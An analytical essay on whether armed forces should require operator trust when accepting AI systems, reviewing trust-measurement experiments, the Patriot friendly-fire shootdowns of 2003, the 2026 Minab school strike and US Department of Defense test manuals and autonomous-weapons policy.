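Porter and Fealing tested whether TOAST scores predicted real choices. They recruited 294 people online to sort hidden objects, which were either bullets for soldiers or empty casings for a warehouse. Participants could sort the objects themselves or leave it to a simulated AI called Helper, which was right 90% of the time for half of them and 60% for the rest. In the last phase, they chose up to 15 times whether to give Helper a block of four objects. Each mistake carried a penalty of 1 to 100 points, depending on the block. The share of people who chose to sort a block themselves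 ranged from 56% to 69% and generally rose with the penalty.

The correlation between people's final TOAST scores and their reliance was −0.03, practically zero. With 294 people, the true correlation probably lies between about −0.15 and 0.08, and even a correlation of −0.15 would mean that TOAST accounted for only about 2% of the variation in reliance. Porter and Fealing also looked at the performance and understanding scores separately, and neither predicted reliance any better.

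This result is a serious problem for anyone who would use TOAST instead of watching operators, but it comes from one experiment with an unusual measure of reliance. Porter and Fealing compared TOAST scores with how steeply each person's choices changed as penalties rose. Someone who used Helper for every block and someone who never used it would both have a slope of zero. People with higher TOAST scores might therefore have used Helper more overall without affecting the correlation. Participants could earn at most $2, and the penalties came in random order. Porter and Fealing suspect that people's choices depended heavily on which blocks they saw first.

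Still, the meal experiment also found no significant link between trust and reliance for the whole decision. On present evidence, testers cannot infer what operators will do from how much the operators say they trust a system.

### Changing scores, tired respondents and combat

A good measure should have test-retest reliability, meaning that it gives similar results when testers repeat it and nothing relevant has changed. Razin and Feigh say the Jian scale has it, but note that results from questionnaires with only one or two questions tend to vary a lot between repetitions.

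Trust is harder to check in this way than, say, eyesight, because it is supposed to change as people learn about a system. Porter and Fealing gave participants TOAST three times. After people had used Helper on single objects, scores fell significantly among those with the 60% version and hardly changed among those with the 90% version. Testers would hope to see this pattern in a measure that responds to performance.

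After the phase with blocks and penalties, however, scores fell by about the same amount in both groups, although Helper was as accurate as before. People may have disliked having to commit to four decisions at once, or they may have judged Helper's mistakes more harshly because of the penalties. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a system that narrowly passed a trust test after the first phase could have failed it after the second, even though its software had not changed.

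Tests also have to last long enough for operators' reliance to stabilize. On average, participants' reliance on Helper became stable after about 15 decisions, but 12% of them never reached a stable level in the five minutes available. A short demonstration would therefore measure many operators too early. A longer trial may also mislead if nothing serious goes wrong in it. The air-traffic research that Razin and Feigh describe found that a single accident damaged trust more than frequent false alarms did, so a month without an accident reveals little about how a crew would react to one.

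These changes are a reason to measure trust often, but Razin and Alexander warn that survey fatigue lowers the quality of answers, whether it comes from one long questionnaire or many short ones. They suggest short surveys during a task and longer ones before and after it. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-question version of the Jian scale for this purpose, which predicted people's intentions similarly to the full scale. An operator who answers it ten times in an exercise gives 30 ratings instead of 120. The short version cannot separate trust from distrust as well as the full one, which is a loss given what Scharowski and colleagues found.

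Trust scores from a laboratory may also not hold in combat. Mezzacappa and colleagues, who work for the US Army, point out that the data behind existing scales come mainly from civilians or young military personnel with little operational experience. Losing a few penalty points in an experiment is very different from being near an armed robot that might shoot the wrong person. The team therefore collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top wargame to live-fire trials with armed drones and four-legged robots.

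Their new questionnaire included comparisons between AI and a "battle buddy" on matters such as covering fire, staying concealed and avoiding friendly casualties. Their analysis of answers from three of the events sorted the questions into four groups. Three concerned following the mission plan, the danger or negligence of the device, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because its questions were positive about trust but counted against it in the analysis. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once, and they plan to improve it.

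Realistic trials are also difficult to run. One live-fire exercise ended after all three drones broke. Only four of the six soldiers testing the robot could finish a round of practice because it malfunctioned. These failures are useful evidence of how soldiers react to unreliable equipment, but they leave few participants for statistical analysis. No trial can fully reproduce the fear and exhaustion of battle, or the presence of an enemy.

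### Teams with several people or machines

Most trust scales measure one person's trust in one machine, but a military crew may include several of each. Krausman, Neubauer and colleagues (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, argue in *Trust Measurement in Human-Autonomy Teams* that such teams need measures of team trust, and they propose a toolkit of methods for teams that work in risky and changing conditions. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the laboratory's version of the toolkit, which is meant to estimate a team's trust in real time from several kinds of data.

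Averaging individual scores is a poor way to measure a team's trust. If four crew members rate their trust in an unmanned vehicle at 7, 7, 5 and 1, the average is a respectable 5. But if the person who rated it 1 has to authorise each shot, the vehicle may never fire. Testers would need to know who distrusts the machine and what that person's job is.

The number of relationships also grows quickly with team size. Three operators who work with four AI agents form 12 pairs of a person and an agent. Measuring each pair once would take 144 answers on the full Jian scale, or 36 on the three-question version, and neither count includes the operators' trust in each other. The pairs are not independent either. Razin and Alexander describe "contagion", in which a failure in one part of a system lowers trust in other parts, whether or not they share the fault. For example, an operator might stop using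 a sound route planner because the target-recognition agent made a mistake.

The Army has tried team measures outside the laboratory. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes their use in 2020 at Fort Carson, Colorado, where crews operated manned vehicles together with armed unmanned ones in live-fire gunnery and training exercises. In a related simulation on a virtual gunnery range, questionnaires and ratings of the team's performance did not fully capture the crew's trust relationships, which supports recording communication and physical signals as well.

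More recent work has not settled on a standard. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) starts from the concern that surveys written for human colleagues or ordinary automation may miss what is particular to human-machine teams. Lee (2025), in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, instead uses questions written for a particular machine and task. One scenario involves an unverified email that seems to come from the company's IT team. The measure, called "responsivity", covers how well an AI system supports people's work in that setting.

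In a pilot, scores were higher for the condition designed to be more responsive, and the tailored questions made the results easier to interpret. Some participants seemed to have copied and pasted their answers, and a questionnaire depends on people making an effort. Lee's team still has to establish how responsivity relates to behaviour. Tailoring questions to one task would also make systems harder to compare, which was a reason for having a standard scale.

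### Whether any measure could fail a system

No existing trust questionnaire is good enough to decide by itself whether a system passes or fails, though random error is not the main obstacle. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, trust ratings of the chatbot that gave right answers had a standard deviation of 1.27, and the trust questions had an alpha of 0.94. By the usual formula, the typical error in one person's score is 1.27 × √(1 − 0.94), or about 0.3 points, so someone who scores 4.6 probably has a true score between 4.0 and 5.2. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by averaging over more operators.

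A larger sample would not establish what the score should be. The chatbot in that video answered every question correctly, and people rated their trust in it 4.57 out of 7. Nobody can say whether this was too little trust or a reasonable response to a short video of easy questions. No rule exists for converting a vehicle-finder's 90% hit rate into a score on the Jian scale or TOAST, so any pass mark would be arbitrary.

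Testers could measure operators' expectations and the program's performance on the same scale by asking operators to predict how many of its next 100 markings will be right. If they predict 90 in fog and the program gets 60 right, their expectations are 30 points too high. This measures a belief about performance, which is only part of trust, but testers can check it against the program's results.

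Physiological measures are less ready to be used as a pass mark, because the same signal can have several causes and a supplier could easily dispute a failure. They are better suited to identifying moments in a trial that testers should examine more closely.

Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are the best candidates because their meaning is clear and testers can set a limit for each based on the harm it would cause. If a force decided that analysts should accept no more than a quarter of the program's wrong markings, Analyst A would exceed the limit and Analyst B would stay within it, although judging the system would require many more analysts and markings. The test would still have to reproduce the time pressure and feedback that analysts would have in service. It would also measure reliance, so a force that used it would be adopting the third position in the debate. Questionnaires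 would then help explain a failure, for example by showing whether analysts accepted wrong markings because they overrated the program or because they had no time to check.

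## The argument that trust needs its own requirement

Supporters of a separate trust requirement accept that a force needs evidence of the five properties. They object that this evidence leaves out the people who use the system. Their case combines four claims:

1. The human-machine team performs the mission, so the team is what a force must assure.
2. The team's performance depends on how far its operators trust the system.
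3. That trust can be wrong even when developers have shown every property of the machine.
4. Forces tend not to fund or test what they do not require.

Razin and Alexander come closest to making the whole argument. They conclude that "focusing on trustworthiness or maximizing trust alone can have disastrous consequences", which warns against two mistakes. Crews may misuse a machine if the force tests only the machine, and may follow it into error if the force only tries to raise their trust. Razin and Alexander want testers to plan for both trustworthiness and trust from the start of development, with money for instruments and surveys. But they do not say that a buyer should refuse a system because its operators trust it too much or too little, so they support a separate test of trust more clearly than a separate condition of acceptance.

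### The team as the thing to assure

Few people would dispute that the team performs the mission. Razin and Alexander imagine a system that is 93% accurate at a task other than the one its operator thinks it is doing. Suppose the vehicle-finding program marks 93 of every 100 armoured vehicles, friendly or enemy, but the analysts believe it marks only enemy ones. The program would pass its test, but the team would report friendly tanks as targets.

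A force could deal with misplaced trust by setting a requirement for the team's results, such as finding 95 of every 100 enemy vehicles and reporting no friendly ones as enemy. That requirement would not have to mention trust, because misplaced trust would lower the team's score. But some of the worst errors are too rare to appear in an ordinary trial, so the requirement could miss them.

The RUSI paper extends the team to commanders, political leaders and the public, who must all trust AI before a force can use it well in command. It argues that trust "is not just a function of the technology's performance and reliability", and that more human oversight of the technology will not prevent misuse. It also argues that the hardest part is the organisation, including how headquarters are structured and how officers' careers work.

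This is a good argument for reform, but it doesn't lead directly to a requirement in a specification, because no supplier can deliver a reorganised headquarters. The phrase "essential requirement", which the paper takes from QinetiQ's earlier report, means that a force needs trust to adapt, much as it needs morale, and a need of this kind has no pass mark. QinetiQ also sells technology to armed forces, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting what they buy.

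One reply to the objection that trust isn't part of the machine is that safety isn't either. In *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains*, Assaad describes safety as "a standard of operation" rather than a capability. Engineers and operators maintain it through measures, procedures and boundaries, and Assaad suggests thinking of trust in the same way. The comparison is useful because armed forces already require safety, even though safety depends on crews, terrain and maintenance as well as equipment.

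But more trust may not be welcome, unlike more safety, which nearly always is. Assaad also moves quickly from trust to how to show that a system is trustworthy. People who hold the outcome view would gladly answer that question, and they could do so without measuring anyone's trust.

A force that assures the team also has to decide which team to assure. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten people in British defence and security and found three ways of talking about trust. Less senior people, mostly in land forces, tended to describe trust as handing over completely. Pilots tended to trust a system only if they kept control of it, and people in technical roles preferred to keep re-evaluating it. One interviewee said "I trust something because I'm told to" when describing the chain of command.

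Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that trust may differ systematically between services and ranks. If so, a larger sample of army analysts would not show how pilots will react. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard also see a tension between trust, which changes constantly, and formal verification, which needs a stable list of desirable properties.

Advocates can reply that a requirement should name the crews it covers, and that testers should repeat the trial when the crews or the software change. Razin and Alexander already want repeated assessment for systems that learn, because a change in either trust or performance can upset the match between them. This answers the objection in principle, but it adds considerable testing. Three types of crew, each tested before fielding and after each of two software updates, would need nine trials.

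### An experiment on identifying aircraft

Better evidence that trust affects performance would come from people doing a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

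Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and time was limited to 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, a supposed team-mate then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their first answer or change it. The researchers varied at random whether the team-mate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether its training and testing were extensive or unfinished, and whether its advice was right.

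People changed their answers after AI advice at different rates depending on their background in AI, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for those with the least background, rose to 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Skill also mattered, as people who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got every one wrong.

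The researchers also measured general trust in AI by asking people how much they agreed with statements such as "I find artificial intelligence sinister." People with above-median trust were substantially more likely to change their answers if the algorithm had been extensively tested, but testing made little difference among people with below-median trust. This result helps the advocates' case because it suggests that evidence of a system's quality may have little effect on operators who already distrust AI.

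The experiment is weaker evidence about harm. Its main outcome was whether people switched answers, which counts those who changed a wrong answer to a right one. The main regression models, which included the type of advice, the difficulty of the round and people's practice scores, explained no more than about 2% of the variation in switching. The participants were also members of the public with no prospect of using such a system in service.

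Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Adjusted for other differences, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

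The cadets' general trust in AI was almost the same as the public's (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), and people's attitudes to AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. So the cadets did better for some reason other than trusting AI less. Kahn and colleagues suggest their training, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%, and took the survey three years later.

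Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret. For the cadets, it is based on 516 trials, about the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice confirmed a cadet's correct first answer, leaving nothing to change.

Together, the two studies support the claim that performance depends on how people use advice, but give much less support to the claim that it depends on how much people say they trust AI.

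### The strike on a school at Minab

A recent strike may have involved over-reliance on AI, but the facts are still unsettled. On 28 February 2026, a US missile hit a primary school at Minab in southern Iran. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120. Press reports citing US officials name over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

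US forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System heavily in the war. Kahn and colleagues say it gets targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Its supplier, Palantir, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

The Pentagon has investigated the school strike but has not published its findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. Lawmakers demanded the results on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) relayed an account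 from officials involved in the investigation, but Press TV is Iranian state television, and a relayed account cannot replace the report itself. Newsweek found that the Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November.

Neither side of the debate can use Minab as evidence yet, because without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven recommended the school as a target, or whether anyone had the time and information to reject it. If a database wrongly listed the building as a military site, analysts working without AI might have made the same mistake, and the remedy would be better data. If someone dismissed a warning because the software had ranked the target highly, the problem would be over-reliance on the software.

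### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Investigators have published much more about the Patriot missile-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot over more than 35 years, explains the history in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, units had guidance not to use automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step. Hawley writes that the Army's self-congratulation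 after the war led to complacency and then to "unwarranted trust" in automatic mode.

The first shootdown happened in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's account. A Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them.

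The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

The operators had little information beyond the symbol and the missing reply. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Coalition aircraft used two identification signals. The operators had not loaded the codes for one, and the Tornado could not answer on the other because its identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about.

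The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered weapons worldwide instead of those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

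Commanders then tried to add a second check before firing. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. While this arrangement was in place, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The director had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries below were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired once it was ready. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

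Accounts differ on how much the operators could have done. Razin and Alexander think they could have stopped both engagements. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not destroying the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

Trust explains the first shootdown better than the second. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a wrong label, partly because their training encouraged them to. In the second, the tactical director also believed a nonexistent missile was real, but gave the order that caused the launch because of a misunderstanding about what the system would do next. That is a failure of understandability, and a more sceptical director might have made the same mistake.

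### Whether a trust requirement would have caught the fault

The Ministry of Defence lists eight groups of contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and trust appears in only one, firing doctrine and training. More specific requirements could have addressed each of the main faults in the two shootdowns.

| Fault | Requirement that would address it directly | Whether a trial of the crew's trust would reveal it |
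|---|---|---|
| Missile criteria too broad for Iraq | Reliability among large numbers of friendly aircraft | Only if friendly aircraft in the trial met the criteria |
| Tornado's identification equipment failed without warning | Reliability, and a cockpit warning for every type of failure | No |
| Codes and communications missing | Checks before a battery begins operations | No |
| Crews had little practice with false alarms | Training in recognising them | Yes, if the trial included false alarms |
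| Making launchers ready caused an automatic launch | Understandability and controllability | Perhaps, if the trial included a change of mode |

A requirement for *high* trust would have made things worse, since the crews' trust was already high. A requirement for calibrated trust might have helped, depending on how testers checked it. Figures in the summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, show why.

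Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign. The Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles and fired on two friendly aircraft. Wrongful engagements therefore made up 18% of its 11 engagements, although there was only one for every 20,500 friendly sorties. An operator who sees a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong. The rate per sortie is badly misleading for this purpose because it can make the system look extremely reliable.

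A test of the team's overall results would probably have missed the problem. At the wartime rate, a trial with 1,000 friendly sorties had a 95% chance of producing no wrongful engagements. Testers would have had to create false tracks and see whether crews fired at them. If crews fired at a quarter of such tracks, a trial with 20 would have had only a 0.3% chance of missing the problem.

This is the best argument for testing operators' responses separately from the machine and the mission's results, but it does not settle what to call the requirement. A requirement that "crews shall recognise and reject false missile tracks" would have led to the same trial without mentioning trust. The Defense Science Board recommended better identification equipment, better shared information and more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training.

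The Patriot's identification and classification were faulty, so it also does not show that trust can be wrong when the machine has every required property. A closer example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and substituted their own wrong judgement.

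### What goes unfunded

The claim that armed forces neglect what they don't require has some support. Assaad points out that the law requires safety assurance for safety-critical systems but doesn't require assurance of trustworthiness, so there is less incentive to provide it. CSET found that defence research had paid less attention to trust in human-machine teams than to technical features meant to build trust into systems, which it calls "necessary, but not sufficient" for calibrated trust. But that finding is about research, and CSET recommends more research, not a new condition for buying equipment.

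Patriot training is more direct evidence. According to Hawley, the Army reduced crews' training and experience levels after 1991. Crews qualified by carrying out set drills correctly, so in practice readiness was measured by those drills. They did not have to show that they could question a doubtful track, and they spent little training time on it.

But a requirement does not guarantee attention either. For about 20 years, systems such as the Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", a phrase that nobody clearly defined. Hawley says the requirement had little effect, and that officials considered it met even if there was little more than a "warm body" at the controls. A vague requirement for trust would probably have little effect too. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises without ever attracting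 enough support for a lasting fix.

Compulsion is not always necessary either. Assaad gives the example of ANCAP, an independent body whose safety ratings for cars in Australia and New Zealand are not mandatory. Manufacturers improved their cars anyway, because they wanted better ratings than their competitors. A published rating can therefore have some of the effect of a requirement, provided a better score means a better product.

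### A target that rewards persuasion

A supplier that has to reach a certain level of operator trust can improve the system, but it usually costs less to improve the demonstration, the display or the training slides. A higher trust score may therefore reflect only better marketing. Razin and Alexander recognise this danger, writing that vendors and contractors generally have an interest in maximising trust. They also cite research in which signs of transparency reassured users whether or not the system was transparent.

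Their main example is Tesla, which a survey in early 2022 found to be the brand people trusted most to develop self-driving cars. They attribute more than 700 crashes to likely overtrust and note that Tesla's cars account for 91% of crashes related to self-driving. These figures don't establish that overtrust caused the crashes, because a company's share of crashes means little without its share of the miles driven, and the crash count alone doesn't show what the drivers believed.

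In the earlier example of the jammed aid, persuasion could pass a trial and still do harm. Suppose operators who disagree with the aid accept its label half the time, whether the label is right or wrong. An impressive demonstration then raises this to nine times in ten.

| Share of the aid's labels accepted in a disagreement | Team accuracy, aid at 90% | Team accuracy, aid jammed to 60% |
|---|---|---|
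| Half | 85% | 70% |
| Nine in ten | 89% | 62% |

In a trial without jamming, the supplier could show higher trust and better results. The harm would appear only when an enemy started jamming. Independent testers could reduce the problem by choosing the conditions and including plenty of errors, but the supplier would still have an incentive to raise trust as long as a higher trust score helped it to pass.

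### Calibration as the requirement

Advocates therefore reply that the requirement should be for calibrated trust. Razin and Alexander say that designers should not necessarily try to maximise trust. Hawley similarly draws on experience to argue that crews should learn when they can trust a system and when they should look more closely. Operators could be overwhelmed during a mass missile attack if they distrust the automation and intervene too much, but they need to be suspicious of it when many friendly aircraft are in the sky.

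This reply removes most of the reward for persuasion. If analysts expect the program to mark 95 items in every 100 correctly and it marks 80 correctly, a supplier that oversells the program makes its own result worse. Suppliers would still have some incentive to persuade operators who start out too distrustful, but that would improve the operators' judgment of the program unless they ended up trusting it too much.

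It also changes what the force is requiring, because a calibration requirement does not demand any particular amount of trust. In the same way, a rule that a fuel gauge must be accurate does not require any particular amount of fuel in the tank. Analysts who correctly expect a program to get 30 markings in 100 right are perfectly calibrated users of a bad program. The force would still need its reliability requirement to reject that program.

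The requirement is still about trust if testers compare the system's performance with operators' stated expectations, because those expectations are part of operators' trust. If testers used rates of over-reliance and under-reliance instead, the advocates would be taking the third position in the debate.

The evidence supports measuring reliance rather than trust. West Point cadets and members of the public trusted AI almost equally, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. In the earlier experiment with the Helper program, trust scores did not predict how people's choices changed with the stakes. A force that wants to stop crews from firing at friendly aircraft would learn more from how crews respond to a false track than from what they think of the system.

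Trust may matter more for decisions that come before the first output, such as whether to use a system at all. The soldiers in Iraq never used their armed robot in the field, so they could not have accepted a wrong output from it or rejected a right one. A trial that ordered them to operate the robot would have hidden the problem. Testers could have found it by letting the soldiers choose whether to take the robot on a mission, and a questionnaire might then have helped explain why they left it behind.

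## How United States defence policy and test manuals treat trust

The US Department of Defense requires its testers to evaluate users' confidence in an AI system, and advises them to measure trust. The department's directives and manuals bind its staff, while its guidebooks and frameworks are only advisory. Its main test documents from 2024 and 2025 do not say how much trust or confidence is enough, so a system can do badly on trust without failing any stated acceptance condition.

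### Ethical principles that leave trust out

In February 2020, the Secretary of Defense set out five ethical principles for AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines each of them in its glossary.

| Principle | What it asks for | Closest of the five properties |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People and AI capabilities exercise appropriate judgement and care | None |
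| Equitable | The AI is fair and unbiased | None |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology, how developers built it and how it operates | Understandability |
| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life | Reliability, safety and security |
| Governable | The AI does its intended job, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves | Controllability |

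Together, the principles cover all five properties, but none of them mentions trust. This is only weak support for the outcome view. The principles are ethical commitments about how the department builds and uses AI, and the department could leave trust out of such a list without having decided against testing it.

Later policies did not add trust to the list. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) combines the principles with six later documents, including the department's 2022 strategy for responsible AI. According to the guidebook, they together call for AI that is safe, secure, effective, governable, accountable, traceable and reliable.

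Some policies do use the word "trustworthy", which describes the system rather than its users. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the department's 2023 strategy for adopting AI calls for constant feedback among developers, users and testers, partly to make AI more trustworthy. The guidebook also notes that an earlier executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI is no longer in force, and that Executive Order 14179 makes American dominance in AI the stated aim of federal policy. The guidebook suggests that the new order may lead testers to pay more attention to bias.

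The 2020 principles still have practical force because Manual 5000.101 requires every programme's test strategy to demonstrate that the system follows them. A programme must therefore show that its system is traceable and governable, but the principles do not require it to show that anyone trusts the system.

### The duty to evaluate confidence

The manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024, requires the armed services' operational test agencies to collect the data needed to judge whether a system is effective and suitable. That judgement must draw on the five principles, the system's safety, interpretability and security, and how well people and the system work together.

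The Department of Defense calls the last of these human-machine integration and lists eight things to evaluate for it. Four of them relate to trust. The right-hand column applies them to the invented vehicle-finding program.

| What testers evaluate | What they might ask about the vehicle-finding program |
|---|---|
| How well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected limits | Can analysts say in advance what it will miss in fog? |
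| The "existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system" | Do analysts have confidence in its markings? |
| Whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it | Do analysts notice when it starts marking farm machinery as tanks? |
| The instructions and resources that users receive | Does the training material explain where the program fails? |

The second item is the closest the manual comes to requiring trust, but its wording causes several problems. "Existence" suggests a yes-or-no question, although confidence can be too high as well as too low. Suppose analysts are sure of the program in fog, where it finds only 40 of every 100 vehicles. A tester who read the item literally would record a good result because the analysts are confident, even though their overconfidence is dangerous. A careful tester would compare the analysts' confidence with the program's performance,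 but the item does not require this.

The item also includes the user's ability to interpret the system's decisions, which is part of understandability. A user can be confident in the system without this ability. For example, an analyst might be certain that a tank is behind a hedge the program marked, without knowing why the program marked it. If testers gave a single answer for the whole item, readers of the report could not tell whether the testers had found confidence or understandability.

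The manual sets no threshold for confidence or accuracy. Each programme's own requirements set the performance that a model must reach, and the glossary defines accuracy as the percentage of a model's predictions that are correct, so a programme only has to add a number. But the glossary does not define confidence. One programme could measure it with the nine statements of TOAST and another by asking its crews a single question, and both could reasonably claim to have complied.

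The guidance on how much testing is enough has a similar gap. Test agencies must define criteria for this, and the manual's two examples are how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the data represent the real operating environment. Neither covers the number of operators or how typical they are, which would matter just as much in a test of confidence.

The manual also lists workload, but describes it as how much work the *system* can handle. Testers need to know the operators' workload as well, because overworked operators may accept outputs they distrust. Testers could measure this under another provision, which calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

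The third item in the table comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance. To find out whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, testers have to make the system behave unexpectedly and watch how users respond. A trial with false missile tracks, of the kind that could have exposed the weakness in Patriot crews' training, would fit this item well. The item has no pass mark either, but testers can observe and count users' reactions.

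All these duties fall on the testers. If crews have no confidence in a system, the agency must take that into account in its evaluation, but the manual does not give the buyer grounds to reject the system. Test organisations also help programme managers with contracts. The contract topics the manual lists are access to the developer's data, models, software and assurance documents, though it allows others.

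### Systems the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. The vehicle-finding program uses this method. The manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and "other advanced types". The Department of Defense plans to update the manual when test procedures for these types mature.

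The manual would therefore not cover a drone that learned to dogfight on its own in simulation, or a language model that drafts plans for a headquarters. Title 10 would still require operational testing for a major weapon programme that used either, but paragraph 3.3, which contains the item on confidence, would not apply.

This gap matters because Kim and colleagues found that fluent explanations from a language model made people more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, so users' confidence in such systems is especially likely to be misleading. The manual does cover at least one of the risks. It defines "hallucination" in its glossary as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, and lists it among the problems that test plans must account for.

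The exclusion is easier to defend on practical grounds. In its guidebook for AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy", partly because people use these models for tasks they weren't trained for. Testers may have to find out which tasks a model does reliably, as well as how well it does the intended one. A binding procedure written too early could lock in poor methods. But confidence is a fact about users, so testers can ask them how confident they are in a language model as easily as in a vehicle-finder.

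### Reviews that can stop a weapon

Autonomous weapons face a stricter process under the binding DoD Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins and again before fielding, so they can stop it, unlike the testers.

According to the Department of Defense's summary, the first review must verify that the weapon's design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The weapon must also finish an engagement in the time its commander intended, get further orders, or break off. Its design and planned use must take account of the risk to anything that is not a target, and there must be adequate plans for testing it. None of these criteria mentions trust. The first comes closest, because operators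 who follow a weapon's every suggestion are exercising little judgement, but it requires only that the design allow people to exercise judgement, not that they will do so.

The directive does refer to confidence. After a weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must watch for changes that call for more testing, to keep "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements. This is assurance in the strict sense, held by the people responsible for the weapon, whereas the confidence in Manual 5000.101 is the user's. Tate's complaint that people talk about trust without saying whose it is applies to both documents, which use "confidence" to mean two different things.

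The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and made only minor changes in its 2023 update, despite AI's progress in between. In its guidebook for autonomous systems, the department attributes this to the directive's focus on decisions, such as selecting and engaging a target, rather than metrics. It cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

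The same reasoning is an argument against writing a trust score into policy, but a weaker one against requiring a process, such as a review of how operators respond when the weapon makes a mistake.

### The 13 concepts of human-systems integration

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published a set of test frameworks in 2024. One covers human-systems integration, which means fitting a system to the people who use it. The framework is advisory. As the Department of Defense summarises it, it has 13 concepts, arranged by the stages of a decision:

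- To observe and orient, users need accurate mental models of the system, awareness of its limits, awareness of the situation, explanations, and information that is objective, useful and interpretable.
- To decide whether to use the system, they are affected by trust and reliance, by workload, and by emergence, which is unexpected behaviour that arises when agents interact.
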